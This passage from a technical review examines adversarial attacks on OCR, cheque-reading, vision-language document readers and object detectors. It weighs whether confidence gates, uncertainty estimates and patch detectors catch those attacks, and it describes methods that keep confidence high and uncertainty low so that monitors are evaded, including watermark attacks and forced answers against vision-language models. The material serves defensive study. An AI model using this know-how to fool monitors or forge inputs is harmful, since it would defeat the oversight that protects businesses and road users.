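The software still has to combine these probabilities into one score per word, and the method it uses can affect whether a gate catches an error. Suppose a smudge makes the reader output 7,840.00 for a printed total of 1,840.00, with a confidence of 0.58 in the first character and 0.99 in each of the other seven. The product of the eight confidences is 0.54, and the lowest is 0.58. Their geometric mean, the eighth root of the product, is 0.93. A gate at 0.9 would stop the invoice if it used the product or the minimum, but would pass it if it used the geometric mean, because the seven high confidences raise the mean above the threshold.

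*Reading Between the Lines* (Yao, Kulshrestha and colleagues, 2025) uses the geometric mean as its baseline score for models that generate text piece by piece. It keeps long answers from scoring low merely because they are long, but it's a poor choice for amounts of money, where the whole error can be one wrong digit. In this example, the error is accidental and the network assigns low confidence to the digit, yet the error still passes the gate.

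### Why attacking the text also raises the score

Developers train a CTC reader by lowering its loss, −log p(t | x), where t is the correct text. An attacker can use the same loss with a wrong text t′, and change the image instead of the network. Song and Shmatikov searched for the image x′ that minimises

c · (−log p(t′ | x′)) + ‖x′ − x‖².

The second term is the squared size of the change, and c sets how much weight the chosen text gets against it.

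Lowering the loss from 1 to 0.1 raises the probability of the chosen text from 0.37 to 0.90. If the reader reports that probability as its confidence, the attack directly optimises the number the gate checks. In the two-position example, suppose the attack raises the probability of the 7 to 0.9 in the first position and 0.6 in the second, and leaves 0.05 for the 1 in each. The text "7" has a probability of about 0.89, and "1" has about 0.02.

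Scores built from individual positions usually rise as well, but less consistently. A network can be almost certain that a line contains a 7 but uncertain where it starts. The text then has a high probability, even though the probability at some positions is split between the 7 and the blank.

The score also depends on when the attack stops. In *Attacking Optical Character Recognition (OCR) Systems with Adversarial Watermarks*, Chen and Xu (2020) hid their changes inside a watermark and altered the revenue figures that a Chinese OCR model read from a company's annual report. Their attack stops as soon as the model outputs the chosen text, when the probability of that text may still be modest. As with DeepFool, testing a gate against this attack could make the gate look more effective than it is.

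### Tesseract in 2018

Song and Shmatikov attacked an early version of Tesseract 4 with full access to its neural network. They took 120 pairs of antonyms with similar spelling, such as "presence" and "absence", rendered the words in 16 fonts, and tried to make Tesseract read each word as its opposite. The attack succeeded in more than 90% of cases for 13 of the fonts. The lowest success rate was 79%, for regular Courier.

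Tesseract can also reject an image as too poor to read, in which case it outputs nothing. It rejected at most 0.83% of the attacked images in any font, so the attacks rarely triggered this built-in quality check. Song and Shmatikov don't report word confidence, so their results don't show how many of the wrong words a confidence threshold would have caught.

They also measured the downstream effect by training two classifiers to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. They chose 250 reviews that the classifiers had labelled correctly from each of two collections, Rotten Tomatoes and IMDB, then altered images of the reviews so that Tesseract would misread selected words. Accuracy fell from 100% to 5% on the Rotten Tomatoes reviews and to 0% on the IMDB reviews. In one review, "a whole lot of fun" became "a whole lot of junk", and the classifier's score for "positive" fell from 0.91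 to 0.07. That is a confidence of 0.93 in the wrong answer, so a second gate at 0.9 would have passed it. The classifier's answer was reasonable for the text it received, which read like a bad review.

Printing is a serious obstacle to this attack. A change must be large to survive a printer and a scanner, but Tesseract rejected most images with changes that large as too noisy. Song and Shmatikov did get Tesseract to read one printed and scanned image of "superiority" as "inferiority", with a change about five times as large as the digital version needed. They drove the loss very low for this image to make the model confident. The attacks also failed on other text recognition systems. One of these, OCRopus, first turns every pixel black or white, which erases almost all of a faint change.

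### Confidence in the wrong amount on a cheque

In *Adversarial Attacks on Binary Image Recognition Systems*, Balkanski, Chase and colleagues (2020) attacked black-and-white images by flipping individual pixels along the edges of characters, choosing those that most reduced the recognition system's confidence in the right answer. For about half of 100 four-letter words, flipping one pixel made Tesseract read another English word.

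They then attacked commercial software that US banks use for cheques deposited by phone, and this time they did measure confidence. The software uses separate models to read the amount in digits and the amount in words. It flags a cheque if the two amounts differ or if confidence is low. A successful attack therefore has to make both models read the same wrong amount with high enough confidence.

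The attack succeeded on 19 of 111 cheques (17.1%). In a reported 76.5% of the successes, both models gave the wrong amount a confidence of at least 50%, though 76.5% of 19 is not a whole number of cheques. In one case, both models read a $401 cheque as $701 with at least 80% confidence.

These figures are direct evidence that a text reader can be confident in an amount an attacker has altered. They don't show how a strict confidence threshold would perform, since 50% is low and the paper doesn't report how many of the wrong amounts scored above 90%. But the search as described ends once the wrong amount scores highest, so a longer search might have reached higher scores. Balkanski and colleagues also did not compare the attacked cheques with smudged or badly photographed ones that the software misread.

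The attack used the confidence scores as its guide. Its high-confidence successes took an average of 1,615 queries to the digit model and 8,757 to the word model. A bank could make this harder by hiding the scores or limiting the number of attempts. Printing would be less of an obstacle than it was for Song and Shmatikov, because a fraudster can replace the phone's camera input with an image file.

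### Invented text on damaged pages

Many current text recognition systems are vision-language models, which generate a page's text one token at a time. Each token's probability depends on the image and on the text so far. The earlier text helps the model read a faint word in a familiar phrase, but it can also lead the model to write text that the image doesn't support.

*When Low CER is Not Enough* (Gardella, Mariño and colleagues, 2026) compared older OCR programs with vision-language models on 175 pages from Uruguay's dictatorship, scanned from microfilm. The best vision-language model got 1.72% of characters wrong on the median page, against 5.74% for the best older program. But when a region contained nothing readable, most of the models examined on that region wrote plausible words there, even when told to mark unreadable text as illegible. Different models invented different words,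 which suggests that the words came from what the models had learned about language and not from the page.

Some models also replaced names and countries with others that fitted the sentence, mostly where the original was clearly legible. A check on image quality would not catch these errors, and a clerk who reads only the output probably wouldn't either, because the text still reads fluently.

All of these errors are accidental. It is not yet known whether confidence falls when they occur, and Gardella and colleagues leave that question to future work. Confidence may stay high, because a common phrase can make the next word likely even if the image adds nothing. Amounts and account numbers are harder to predict from the surrounding text, so invented ones may get lower scores, but this needs measuring.

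### Attacks on generative readers

Attacks on these readers have had very different results, depending on what the attacker knows and wants. In *Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek-OCR against an attacker who sees only the text it returns. The attack tries small random changes and compares the outputs, using up to 181 queries per page. It succeeded on none of the nine pages, where success meant that the output lost almost all similarity to the original. Attempts to produce a chosen text on Chinese pages did not change the output at all.

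The attack did cause some large failures on demonstration pages. One output grew from 7,775 to 27,411 characters as the model repeated itself, and another shrank from 4,182 to 1,151. A simple check on length or repetition could catch such outputs without a confidence score. The pilot was small, so it is weak evidence that the model is safe, but it suggests that breaking a transcription is much easier than changing one amount in it.

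An attacker with access to the part of the model that processes images can do far more damage. *When Watermarks Turn Adversarial* (Han, Dang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that puts a repeated "confidential" watermark over scanned documents and alters only the pixels inside its letters. The attack optimises these pixels to make the model's internal representation of the page as unlike the original as possible. The table shows how often two models then failed on questions they had answered correctly without a watermark.

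| Change to the page | Qwen2.5-VL | InternVL2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary watermark | 4.0% | 8.9% |
| Watermark with random changes | 5.2% | 8.3% |
| Optimised watermark | 96.8% | 71.9% |

Fifteen volunteers judged all the original text on the pages readable in about 98% of their ratings, whether the watermark was ordinary or optimised.

However, this attack does not aim for a particular wrong answer, and a refusal or an irrelevant answer counts as a success. It does not reward high confidence, and Han and colleagues' main results do not include confidence scores. Its success also depends on details of the system. When the researchers limited the longer side of each image to 1,280 pixels, the failure rate for Qwen2.5-VL dropped to 16.6%, compared with 9.1% with an ordinary watermark. An attack designed for several image sizes raised the failure rate to 32.9%.

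Another experiment shows how an error can occur before there is any word to score. The document reader MinerU2.5 first finds the regions of a page and then reads each one. Han and colleagues measured errors in its text on a scale where 0 means a perfect match. The error was 0.85 on attacked pages. It fell to 0.07 when they kept the attacked image but restored the layout from the clean page, and was 0.84 when they used the clean image with the attacked layout. On 37 of the 200 attacked pages, the first stage found no regions. A word-confidence gate cannot flag text that MinerU2.5 never read, so the system also needs a check for missing fields.

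Pintore, Pintor and colleagues (2025) came closer to the invoice fraud in *Counterfeit Answers*. They attacked two smaller models, Pix2Struct and Donut, that answer questions about invoices directly from the image. With full access to the model, they forced a chosen answer to one question in nearly 100% of cases for Pix2Struct and just under 80% for Donut. Answers to other questions about the same invoice mostly did not change. The chosen answers were phrases such as "No Answer". They say the method extends to amounts, but did not test this.

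The attacks on Pix2Struct and Donut probably differ in the confidence they produce. The Pix2Struct attack keeps rewarding a higher probability for the chosen answer. The Donut attack stops pushing a token once it is the most likely one, which could happen at a probability of 0.4. This difference is inferred from the loss functions, because neither attack comes with confidence measurements.

### Readers that decline to answer

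If a generative reader's token probabilities are unreliable, its internal activity may better indicate when it should abstain. Yao and colleagues trained probes on this activity to predict whether the reader's answer about text in an image or video was correct. They measured abstention accuracy, roughly the share of cases where the system either gave a correct answer or withheld a wrong one. The averages below are for Qwen2.5-VL on four datasets.

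| How the system decides | Abstention accuracy |
|---|---|
| The model may answer "I don't know" | 0.427 |
| The model rates its own answer | 0.604 |
| Agreement among several answers | 0.646 |
| Token probability | 0.669 |
| A model trained to judge answers | 0.722 |
| Probes on internal activity | 0.750 |

The probes did best, but they still made the wrong decision in a quarter of cases. They were also less accurate on unfamiliar data. When Yao and colleagues trained them on one dataset and tested them on the other three, the probes' average accuracy was between 0.54 and 0.67, depending on the training set. But probes trained on ordinary images coped well with several artificial problems, including covered text, added noise and questions about text that wasn't there.

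All of these difficulties are accidental or natural. Yao and colleagues did not test the probes on attacked images, and Khanmohammadi and colleagues have shown that an attacker can reverse the scores of similar probes on other models. Adding probes to the text gate may well be worthwhile because they could catch more misread scans, but their accuracy on such scans does not show how well they would perform against a forger.

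### One altered amount

Suppose a supplier is owed 1,840.00 and wants 7,840.00. The manager who approves the invoice would see the higher figure if it were printed, so the supplier emails an image that a person reads as 1,840.00 and the software reads as 7,840.00. The table compares this image with a smudge that causes the same misreading. The confidences are invented for illustration, and the text gate uses the product, which is the strictest of the three word scores.

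| Stage | Smudged scan | Attacked scan |
|---|---|---|
| Text read | 7,840.00 | 7,840.00 |
| Confidence in the first digit | 0.58 | 0.97 |
| Confidence in each other character | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Word score | 0.54 | 0.90 |
| Text gate at 0.9 | stops | passes |
| Field label and confidence | not reached | "total due", 0.99 |
| Field gate at 0.9 | not reached | passes |
| Outcome | clerk corrects the total | company overpays by 6,000.00 |

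The field gate checks only the label, so only the text gate could have caught the error. Raising the text gate's threshold to 0.95 would stop this image, but it would also stop any clean eight-character total in which each character is read with 0.99 confidence, because the product of those confidences is 0.92.

Checking the arithmetic is more useful. If the invoice lists a subtotal of 1,600.00 and tax of 240.00, the altered total no longer matches their sum. The supplier would have to make the subtotal read 7,600.00, and if the software checks the tax rate, the tax would have to change too. Each extra figure makes the attack harder. In Pintore and colleagues' tests, success against Donut fell almost to zero when they tried to force two answers at once, although success against Pix2Struct declined only gradually. The banks' cheque software already required two amounts to agree, and the attack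 still got past it on about one cheque in six.

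## Object detectors: hidden objects and false objects

An object detector, such as the one that feeds a driving planner, has to find the objects in an image as well as label them, so an attacker can get past a gate in two ways. The attacker can lower a real object's score until the detector stops reporting it, which leaves the gate nothing to check, or add a false object and raise its score above the gate's threshold.

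### From candidate boxes to a list of objects

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AdROD*, describe how YOLO, a widely used family of fast detectors, scores what it finds. The detector considers many candidate boxes spread over the image. For each one it outputs a position and size, an objectness score o for whether the box contains any object at all, and a confidence p_c for each class c. The score of the box is

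o · max_c p_c.

A stop sign with an objectness of 0.9 and a class confidence of 0.95 therefore scores about 0.86.

Most candidates contain nothing, and several may cover the same object, so a step called non-maximum suppression shortens the list. It drops every box that scores below a cut-off, which Wu and colleagues set at 0.3. It then keeps the highest-scoring box, removes any others that overlap it too much, and repeats this with the boxes that remain. The measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, and Wu and colleagues set the limit at 0.4. Only the boxes it keeps reach the planner, or any gate in front of it.

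### Hiding an object

Suppose an attack lowers the stop sign's objectness from 0.9 to 0.2. The score falls to 0.19 and the detector drops the box, so the planner receives the same list it would on a road without a stop sign. A rule that stops the car when confidence is low does not trigger, because no low-confidence box reaches it.

The attacker usually prints a patch and sticks it on or near the object. *Breaking the Illusion* (Schack, Petrovic and Saukh, 2024) tested the YOLOv5 detector with household objects on a tabletop and used a picture of a person in place of a real one. The table shows the detector's mean confidence in four of the objects when a square patch partly covered them.

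| Width of patch | Picture of a person | Potted plant | Bottle | Tennis racket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| 4 cm | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| 7 cm | 0.17 | 0.52 | 0.00 | 0.86 |
| 11 cm | 0 | 0.46 | 0 | 0.09 |
| 16 cm | 0 | – | – | 0 |

A large patch would lower confidence even if it were plain cardboard, because it covers part of the object. To rule this out, Schack and colleagues repeated the measurements with a control patch of random noise. They attributed a drop in confidence to the attack only if confidence was at least 0.3 higher with the control patch. The dashes mark sizes at which the patch covered too much of the object to tell. The 4 cm result for the person cannot have met this rule, since the control score would have had to be at least 0.98, and the detector gave only 0.70 with no patch at all. That result is better read as evidence that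 a small patch has almost no effect. The 11 cm result is the important one, because confidence was still at least 0.3 with the control patch but fell to zero with the attack patch.

A hiding attack that only partly succeeds is easier to notice than one that fully succeeds. The potted plant's score fell to about 0.5 but stayed above a cut-off of 0.3, so a gate would still receive the box and could trigger a request for help.

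Optimised patches also lowered detection scores more than random-noise controls did in a larger test. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, measured mean average precision, a standard score for how well a detector finds and labels objects. On a collection of everyday photographs, YOLOv5 scored 60.1% with random-noise patches on the objects and 23.6% with optimised ones. SSD, a detector that the attack had not used to make the patch, scored 56.2% with random noise and 32.1% with optimised patches.

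A patch need not touch an object to hide it. In *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection*, Lee and Kolter (2019) made a patch that can suppress every detection in an image, including objects some distance from the patch. Schack and colleagues found that this kind of patch has a limited range. In their scene, it stopped hiding a tennis racket when the two were about 400 pixels apart.

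Lowering the cut-off might help by letting weak boxes reach the gate. Wu and colleagues show an attacked stop sign that reappears this way, along with a false detection. But an attacker can also push the objectness score lower. One attack in *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection* (2019) is designed to bring it below 0.005, and a cut-off that low would let through a very large number of empty boxes.

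### Adding or relabelling an object

A creation attack makes the detector report an object that isn't there, and a relabelling attack makes it assign the wrong class to a real object. Some attacks both create a false object and hide real ones. The targeted version of *DPatch* (2018) uses a patch as small as 40 by 40 pixels, which the detector reports as an object while missing everything else in the image.

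Creating an object can be easier than hiding one. *Out-of-the-box* (Navaratnarajah, Kelly and Chockler, 2025) compared attacks on a recent YOLO model, using photographs in which the model had found exactly one object. An attack that changed at most 0.5% of the pixel values removed the detection in 76.9% of cases, changed its label in 5.6% and added a false object in 88.2%. The corresponding rates for the black-box Square attack were 27.7%, 5.4% and 79.2%. False objects were probably easier to create because any false object counted as a success, so an attack needed to raise only one of many candidate boxes that contained no object above the cut-off. Creating a particular object in a particular place should be harder.

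The scores of these false objects are less well documented than their number. Navaratnarajah and colleagues give a few examples based on a photograph of a car that YOLO had detected with a confidence of 0.54. They made simple changes to the photograph, such as shifting or brightening some pixels. One change turned the car into a truck at 0.42, another produced a bench at 0.40, and a third produced two trucks at 0.35 and 0.31. A gate at 0.5 would have stopped all of them. Nobody had optimised these changes to raise a score, so they provide little evidence of how high a score a determined attacker could reach. An attack that keeps raising the score after the box appears should reach higher scores, as the attacks with a margin did on classifiers, but average scores for such objects are needed to show how much higher.

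The two kinds of attack also make it hard to choose thresholds. Suppose the detector drops boxes below 0.3 and the planner requests help with any box between 0.3 and 0.7. A hiding attack has to bring the score below 0.3, and a creation attack has to raise it above 0.7. Raising both thresholds makes creation harder but hiding easier, and lowering them does the reverse. Widening the band hinders both attacks but causes more false alarms.

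### Disagreement between detectors

Even if one detector's score is unreliable, several detectors might give an attacked object different scores. Wu and colleagues' system, AdROD, randomly generates ten variants of a detector for every frame and gives each one its own scrambled version of the image. A patch made for the original detector fools some variants and not others, so the objectness of an attacked sign might be 0.1 in one and 0.7 in another. An ordinary false detection tends to get similar scores from all of them.

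AdROD treats variation in a box's objectness as uncertainty and ranks the candidate boxes in each frame from most to least uncertain. Attacked objects are concentrated near the top of this ranking. The system keeps boxes with a confidence of at least 0.5 and also considers lower-confidence boxes if they are among the ten most uncertain. It then combines the result with the original detector's output.

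In photographs, one patch made the undefended detector miss, mislabel or misplace 72.8% of stop signs. AdROD reduced this to 19.5%. In a separate test on a moving vehicle, it reduced the rate from 75.9% to 31.0%. But running all ten variants for this protection cut the speed on an embedded computer from 66.9 to 5.4 frames per second.

These figures are for attackers who did not take AdROD into account. Wu and colleagues also tested attackers who knew everything about the defence, including how it generates its variants, except the random numbers in use at that moment. The best of these attacks succeeded on 25.7% of the signs. Another version, which tried to make the variants agree so that the sign would not stand out as uncertain, did worse. Wu and colleagues attribute this to a conflict between hiding the sign and keeping the scores similar.

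This is better evidence than most monitors have, but the attacks may not have been as strong as possible. A patch optimised against two sample variants hid 62% of the signs from the *undefended* detector, while one optimised against ten hid only 22%. This suggests the optimisation was working poorly, so a better method might find more damaging patches. AdROD also covers only attacks that hide objects.

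The system's uncertainty ranking also can't show whether a frame has been attacked, because every frame has a most uncertain box. The ranking helps the system decide which low-confidence boxes to keep. Detecting an attack would require a fixed threshold of disagreement that clean frames rarely reach.

### Looking for the patch itself

Another kind of monitor searches the image for signs of tampering instead of examining the objects. *Detection of Uncertainty in Exceedance of Threshold (DUET)* (Chua, Yu and colleagues, 2023) trains a network to mark which pixels belong to an adversarial patch. The network makes several predictions with randomly varied weights, which gives a range of probabilities that each pixel belongs to a patch. DUET treats a pixel as clean only if the upper end of that range, after calibration, is no higher than a threshold. Uncertainty can therefore lead to a warning,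 as it should in a fail-safe trigger. With a threshold of 0.5, for example, a pixel with a typical probability of 0.3 and an upper end of 0.6 counts as suspicious.

Chua and colleagues scored the overlap between the marked and true areas, where 1 is perfect. On the kind of patch used in training, the standard version scored 0.92 and an ordinary network scored 0.87. On a different kind, their scores dropped to 0.65 and 0.52. Other versions, which varied the weights in different layers, scored up to 0.91 on the second kind, but a developer could not have known in advance which version would score best.

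None of the attackers knew about DUET. The patches came from standard attacks on classifiers, and the images showed flowers, road signs and food, so the results don't show how well DUET would protect a detector in traffic. Experiments with other patch detectors suggest that an attacker who knew about DUET would be a serious problem. In *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection*, adding the patch detector to the attack's objective was enough to fool the patch detector, and the attack remained about as effective against the object detector. Zhu, Su and colleagues (2021), in *You Cannot Easily Catch Me*, got a similar result by making the patch small and matching its texture to the scene.

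### Uncertainty in segmentation

A segmentation model labels every pixel, for example as road, car or person. Since it gives each pixel a full set of class probabilities, a monitor can check the whole image even when an object has vanished from it. Maag and Fischer (2023), in *Uncertainty-Based Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Semantic Segmentation*, measured uncertainty by entropy, which for a pixel with class probabilities p_c is

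−Σ_c p_c log p_c.

With two classes, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give an entropy of 0.69, and probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 give 0.20. The simplest monitor averages the entropy over the image and compares the result with a threshold. A more complex monitor also uses other measures of uncertainty and the average probability of each class. It is trained on one kind of attack to recognise others.

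The second monitor did well against an attack that erased pedestrians from street scenes and left most of the image alone, correctly sorting 96.9% of the images into clean and attacked. This figure is somewhat inflated, because Maag and Fischer tried 40 thresholds and reported the best result.

The monitors did worse against a strong attack similar to PGD. On a collection of everyday photographs, the model mislabeled 81% of the pixels under the attack's strongest version. It often confidently labeled a few large regions that covered the image, so the average entropy fell below its level on clean images. An alarm for high entropy would miss this. One that also flagged unusually low entropy could catch it, but an attacker who knew about the alarm could aim for a normal value.

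Maag and Fischer did not test such an attacker. They gave attackers full access to the segmentation model but assumed that the monitor was secret or that nobody attacked it. Their results show that many existing attacks leave traces in the model's uncertainty, but not whether an attack designed to avoid those traces would still work.

### Checks over time

A car's camera captures a stop sign in many frames, and a patch rarely works in all of them. In Wu and colleagues' outdoor test, a patch had no effect at 12 to 20 metres, hid the sign in 78% of frames at 8 to 12 metres and in all frames at 4 to 8 metres, and then became less effective again. A second version of AdROD uses this by tracking each object and predicting where it should appear next. If an object vanishes abruptly and stays missing for three frames, the system turns on the extra detectors. The disappearance itself serves as the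 warning, so the system does not need a confidence score for the missing sign.

This version failed on an average of 5.8% of frames in the outdoor test, compared with 2.5% for the version that runs all the time, but it adds almost no overhead when there is no attack. Reacting after a single missing frame lowered the failures to 3.3%, but then almost every brief lapse of the detector set off the defence. The tracker also needs at least one detection of the object. In a simulation at 40 km/h, the car had fewer frames in which to detect the stop sign and occasionally missed it. Wu and colleagues tested informed attackers on still photographs, so their results do not show how well the tracker would work against a patch designed to defeat it.

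Commercial cars appear to use a longer memory. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested published hiding attacks on four car models and found that only 2 of 30 combinations of attack, sign and car worked, though those two worked every time. One likely reason is that once the cars detect a sign, they remember it until they have passed it. An attack that hides a sign therefore has to work at every moment when the car could detect it, whereas a false sign has to be detected only once.

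If an attack succeeds with probability p at each of n independent moments, the chance of hiding a sign throughout is pⁿ, and the chance of creating a false one at least once is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.9 and n = 10, these are 35% and almost 100%. Neighbouring frames are not independent, but hiding a sign throughout is still harder than creating a false one once. A system that remembers the signs it has detected is therefore less vulnerable to hidden signs but more vulnerable to false ones. Requiring a sign to appear in several frames before the system acts on it makes false signs harder to create and real signs easier to hide.

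### A second sensor

Many self-driving systems combine a camera with LiDAR, which measures distances with laser pulses. A printed sticker changes what the camera records but hardly affects the LiDAR, so the LiDAR can still detect the object. This defense works as long as the attacker cannot fool both sensors at once.

Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, hid objects from a system that combines camera and LiDAR data by changing an object's shape, which affects both the camera image and the pattern of laser reflections. They started with a digital model of an ordinary object, such as a traffic cone, and moved points on its surface until the system no longer detected it. The altered cone looked slightly worn or broken. They assumed that the attacker knew the system.

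The attack succeeded in more than 91% of cases on recorded driving scenes, across three types of object. Cao and colleagues then 3D-printed the objects. A real LiDAR failed to detect one of them in 107 of 108 frames, and in a small-scale model of a road, both sensors missed the objects at 85 to 90% of the positions tested. In a driving simulator, a car running the open-source system Apollo hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and never hit a normal one.

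The second sensor made the attack harder because the attacker had to design and print a solid object instead of using a sticker. But an alarm that fires when the camera and the LiDAR disagree would not have gone off when both missed the cone.

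## Uncertainty from repeated or multiple predictions

A system with only one sensor can still look for disagreement. It can make several predictions from the same input with slightly different networks and stop when they differ, much as AdROD does with its ten detector variants. In the invoice system, repeated readings of a smudged digit might be 1 on some runs and 7 on others, even if the average confidence is high enough to pass the gate. The same check would catch a forged digit if its readings also varied.

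### Three ways to calculate uncertainty

Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random selection of a network's internal units at each step, so that the network doesn't come to depend on any one of them. Developers normally turn it off after training. In Monte Carlo dropout they leave it on and run the same input many times, so that each run uses a slightly different network. If p_t is the list of class probabilities from run t and there are T runs, a common measure of uncertainty is

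U(x) = (1/T) Σ_t ‖p_t‖² − ‖(1/T) Σ_t p_t‖²,

where ‖p‖² is the sum of the squared probabilities. This equals the variance of each class's probability across the runs, added up over the classes. Suppose three runs give a digit probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.7 of being a 1, and assign the rest to 7. The first term is 0.633 and the second is 0.58, so the uncertainty is 0.053. If all three runs gave 0.7, it would be zero.

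A deep ensemble replaces the random runs with several networks, each trained separately from different random starting weights. The system averages their probabilities and measures disagreement with the same formula, or takes the entropy of the average. Five networks need about five times as much computing as one. *VOLTA* (2026) reviews research in which ensembles do better than dropout on unfamiliar data when nobody is attacking.

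DUQ, short for deterministic uncertainty quantification, needs only one network and one run. Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*, replaced the softmax with distances. The network turns the input into a list of features, and each class has a centroid, a running average of the features of its training examples. The score for class c is

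K_c(x) = exp(−d_c² / (2σ²)),

where d_c² is the average squared gap between the input's features, weighted for that class, and the centroid, and σ sets how quickly the score falls with distance. The class with the highest score is the answer, and the distance to its centroid is the uncertainty. With σ = 0.1, an average squared gap of 0.002 gives a score of 0.90 and a gap of 0.06 gives 0.05. The scores don't have to add up to 1, so an input can score low for every class. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, still counts the need for only one network as the main advantage of such methods.

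DUQ fails if the network gives a strange input the same features as a familiar one. Training therefore penalizes scores that respond too little or too much to changes in the input. Van Amersfoort and colleagues found that this penalty helps but could not fully explain why. On a toy problem with two crescent-shaped classes, DUQ was certain only near the training data. An ensemble was certain everywhere except along the decision boundary, because its networks had learned such similar solutions.

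### Ambiguous data and lack of knowledge

A prediction can be uncertain because the data are ambiguous, as with a handwritten 3 that looks like an 8. This is aleatoric uncertainty, and more training examples would not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and more examples can reduce it. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone judging whether a mushroom is poisonous without knowing anything about mushrooms.

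Comparing several predictions can help distinguish uncertainty caused by ambiguous input from uncertainty caused by missing knowledge. Suppose two networks both give a smudged digit a probability of 0.5 of being a 1 and 0.5 of being a 7. The entropy of the average is 0.69, but the variance is zero because the networks agree that the digit is ambiguous. If instead one network gives 0.99 to 1 and the other gives 0.99 to 7, the average and its entropy are the same, but the variance of each probability is 0.24. Researchers therefore usually treat variance as a sign of missing knowledge. DUQ responds to both kinds of uncertainty but has no formal way to separate them.

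If an attack makes both networks give 0.99 to 7, the entropy and the variance are both low.

### Dropout as a detector

In *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017) proposed using dropout uncertainty to detect attacks. They argued that attacked images lie away from the kind of data the network was trained on, where versions of the network with different units randomly dropped should disagree. They ran each image through the network 50 times and compared every attacked image with a copy that had random changes of about the same size. The table shows how often the attacked image had the higher uncertainty.

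| Attack | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Fast sign attack | 79.5% | 68.2% |
| Many steps, stopping when the label changes | 99.5% | 83.3% |
| Many steps, continuing well past that point | 35.6% | 3.6% |
| Carlini and Wagner's attack on few pixels | 96.6% | 88.2% |

Most of these results supported the idea, but the third row shows the opposite. On CIFAR-10, the random changes lowered accuracy from 82.6% to 79.2%, while the longer attack lowered it to less than 1%. The network was therefore almost always more certain about images it got wrong than about noisy copies it mostly got right. The comparison matches the changes by size, not by how much they reduce accuracy, but it does show that an attack can lower the uncertainty without targeting it.

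Feinman and colleagues' final detector did better on these images because it also used a score for how unfamiliar an input was. Its overall AUROC was 0.86 on CIFAR-10 and 0.93 on digits, but they had trained it on examples of the same attacks.

### Why attacked predictions can agree

A simple example with three linear classifiers shows why the longer attack lowers uncertainty. Suppose the classifiers assign logits of 0.6, 1.0 and 1.4 to a clean image of class A, and an attack lowers all three logits by the same amount.

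| Logits lowered by | Probability of A in each classifier | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.65, 0.73, 0.80 | 0.0041 |
| 1 | 0.40, 0.50, 0.60 | 0.0065 |
| 2 | 0.20, 0.27, 0.35 | 0.0041 |
| 4 | 0.03, 0.05, 0.07 | 0.0002 |

The gaps between the logits are the same in every row. The variance is highest at the decision boundary, where a small difference in logits changes the probability most. It shrinks as all three classifiers' probabilities for the wrong class approach 1.

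The example assumes that one change to the image moves all the classifiers in the same direction. Real networks are less alike, but those trained on similar data often make the same mistakes on attacked images. An attacker can also search for a shared mistake by changing the image to reduce the networks' total loss for a chosen wrong label. Any network that still gives the right answer adds a large loss to the total, so the search keeps changing the image to fool it.

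An attacker can keep the uncertainty low without calculating it, by making every run confident in the same wrong label. If every run gives that label a probability of at least 1 − a, then U(x) can't exceed 2a². For example, if every run gives it at least 0.9, the uncertainty is at most 0.02. Disagreement is useful against an attacker only if no permitted change can make the networks confident in the same wrong answer.

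### Carlini and Wagner's reply

Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested this detector and nine others in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*. With a threshold of 0.02, dropout uncertainty caught 96% of adversarial examples from two older attacks on handwritten digits and raised false alarms on fewer than 1% of clean images. It also caught 75% of examples from their own stronger attack on digits and 95% on CIFAR-10, as long as the attack was not designed to evade the detector.

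In their first attempt to evade the detector, they added the uncertainty to the attack's objective, but the detector still caught 60% of the images. The parts of the objective were hard to balance during the search because the uncertainty depends on softmax probabilities, which can change by several orders of magnitude.

They then averaged the attack's loss over sampled networks, each with its dropout choices fixed, so that the attack had to produce the chosen label in all of them. This fooled the detector 98% of the time. They didn't need to know which units dropout would switch off during the check, because a change that works on many random versions of the network usually works on new ones too. On digits, 90% of the attacked images also fooled a separate network trained on different data. Making the changes 15% larger raised this to 98%.

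The attack did need larger changes to the input to get past the detector. On digits, the average size of the change rose from 2.05 to 3.68, which is close to what a person would notice. On CIFAR-10 it rose about fivefold but remained invisible. Carlini and Wagner called dropout the only one of the ten defences they had not completely broken, and considered randomisation the most promising direction for future work.

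### High confidence with low uncertainty

Another group's work changed direction in a similar way. In *How Wrong Am I?* (2017), Grosse, Pfaff and colleagues found that simple uncertainty thresholds rejected attacked inputs in many cases. They used Gaussian processes, models that calculate their own uncertainty from how well the training data cover an input.

A year later, *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings* (Grosse, Smith and colleagues, 2018) presented an attack against both signals. The attack searches for the smallest change that gives the wrong class a confidence above 0.95 without raising the uncertainty above its original value. It succeeded on every input tested against a Gaussian process classifier, although the confidence often reached only about 0.948, just below the target.

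Keeping the uncertainty low required only slightly larger changes to the input. In the task of telling a 3 from an 8, the average change per feature was 0.029 when the attack required only high confidence and 0.030 when it also limited uncertainty. For spam emails, the figures were 0.006 and 0.008.

They then gave the attacked inputs to Bayesian neural networks, which represent their weights as probability distributions and so produce a range of predictions. These networks were often wrong with high confidence and low uncertainty, even though the attack had used a different kind of model. On inputs from a standard attack on an ordinary network, high uncertainty still tended to indicate an error. The tasks were small, with two classes each and 750 training examples for the attacked model, so the success rates may not carry over to larger systems.

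### Attacks on the uncertainty alone

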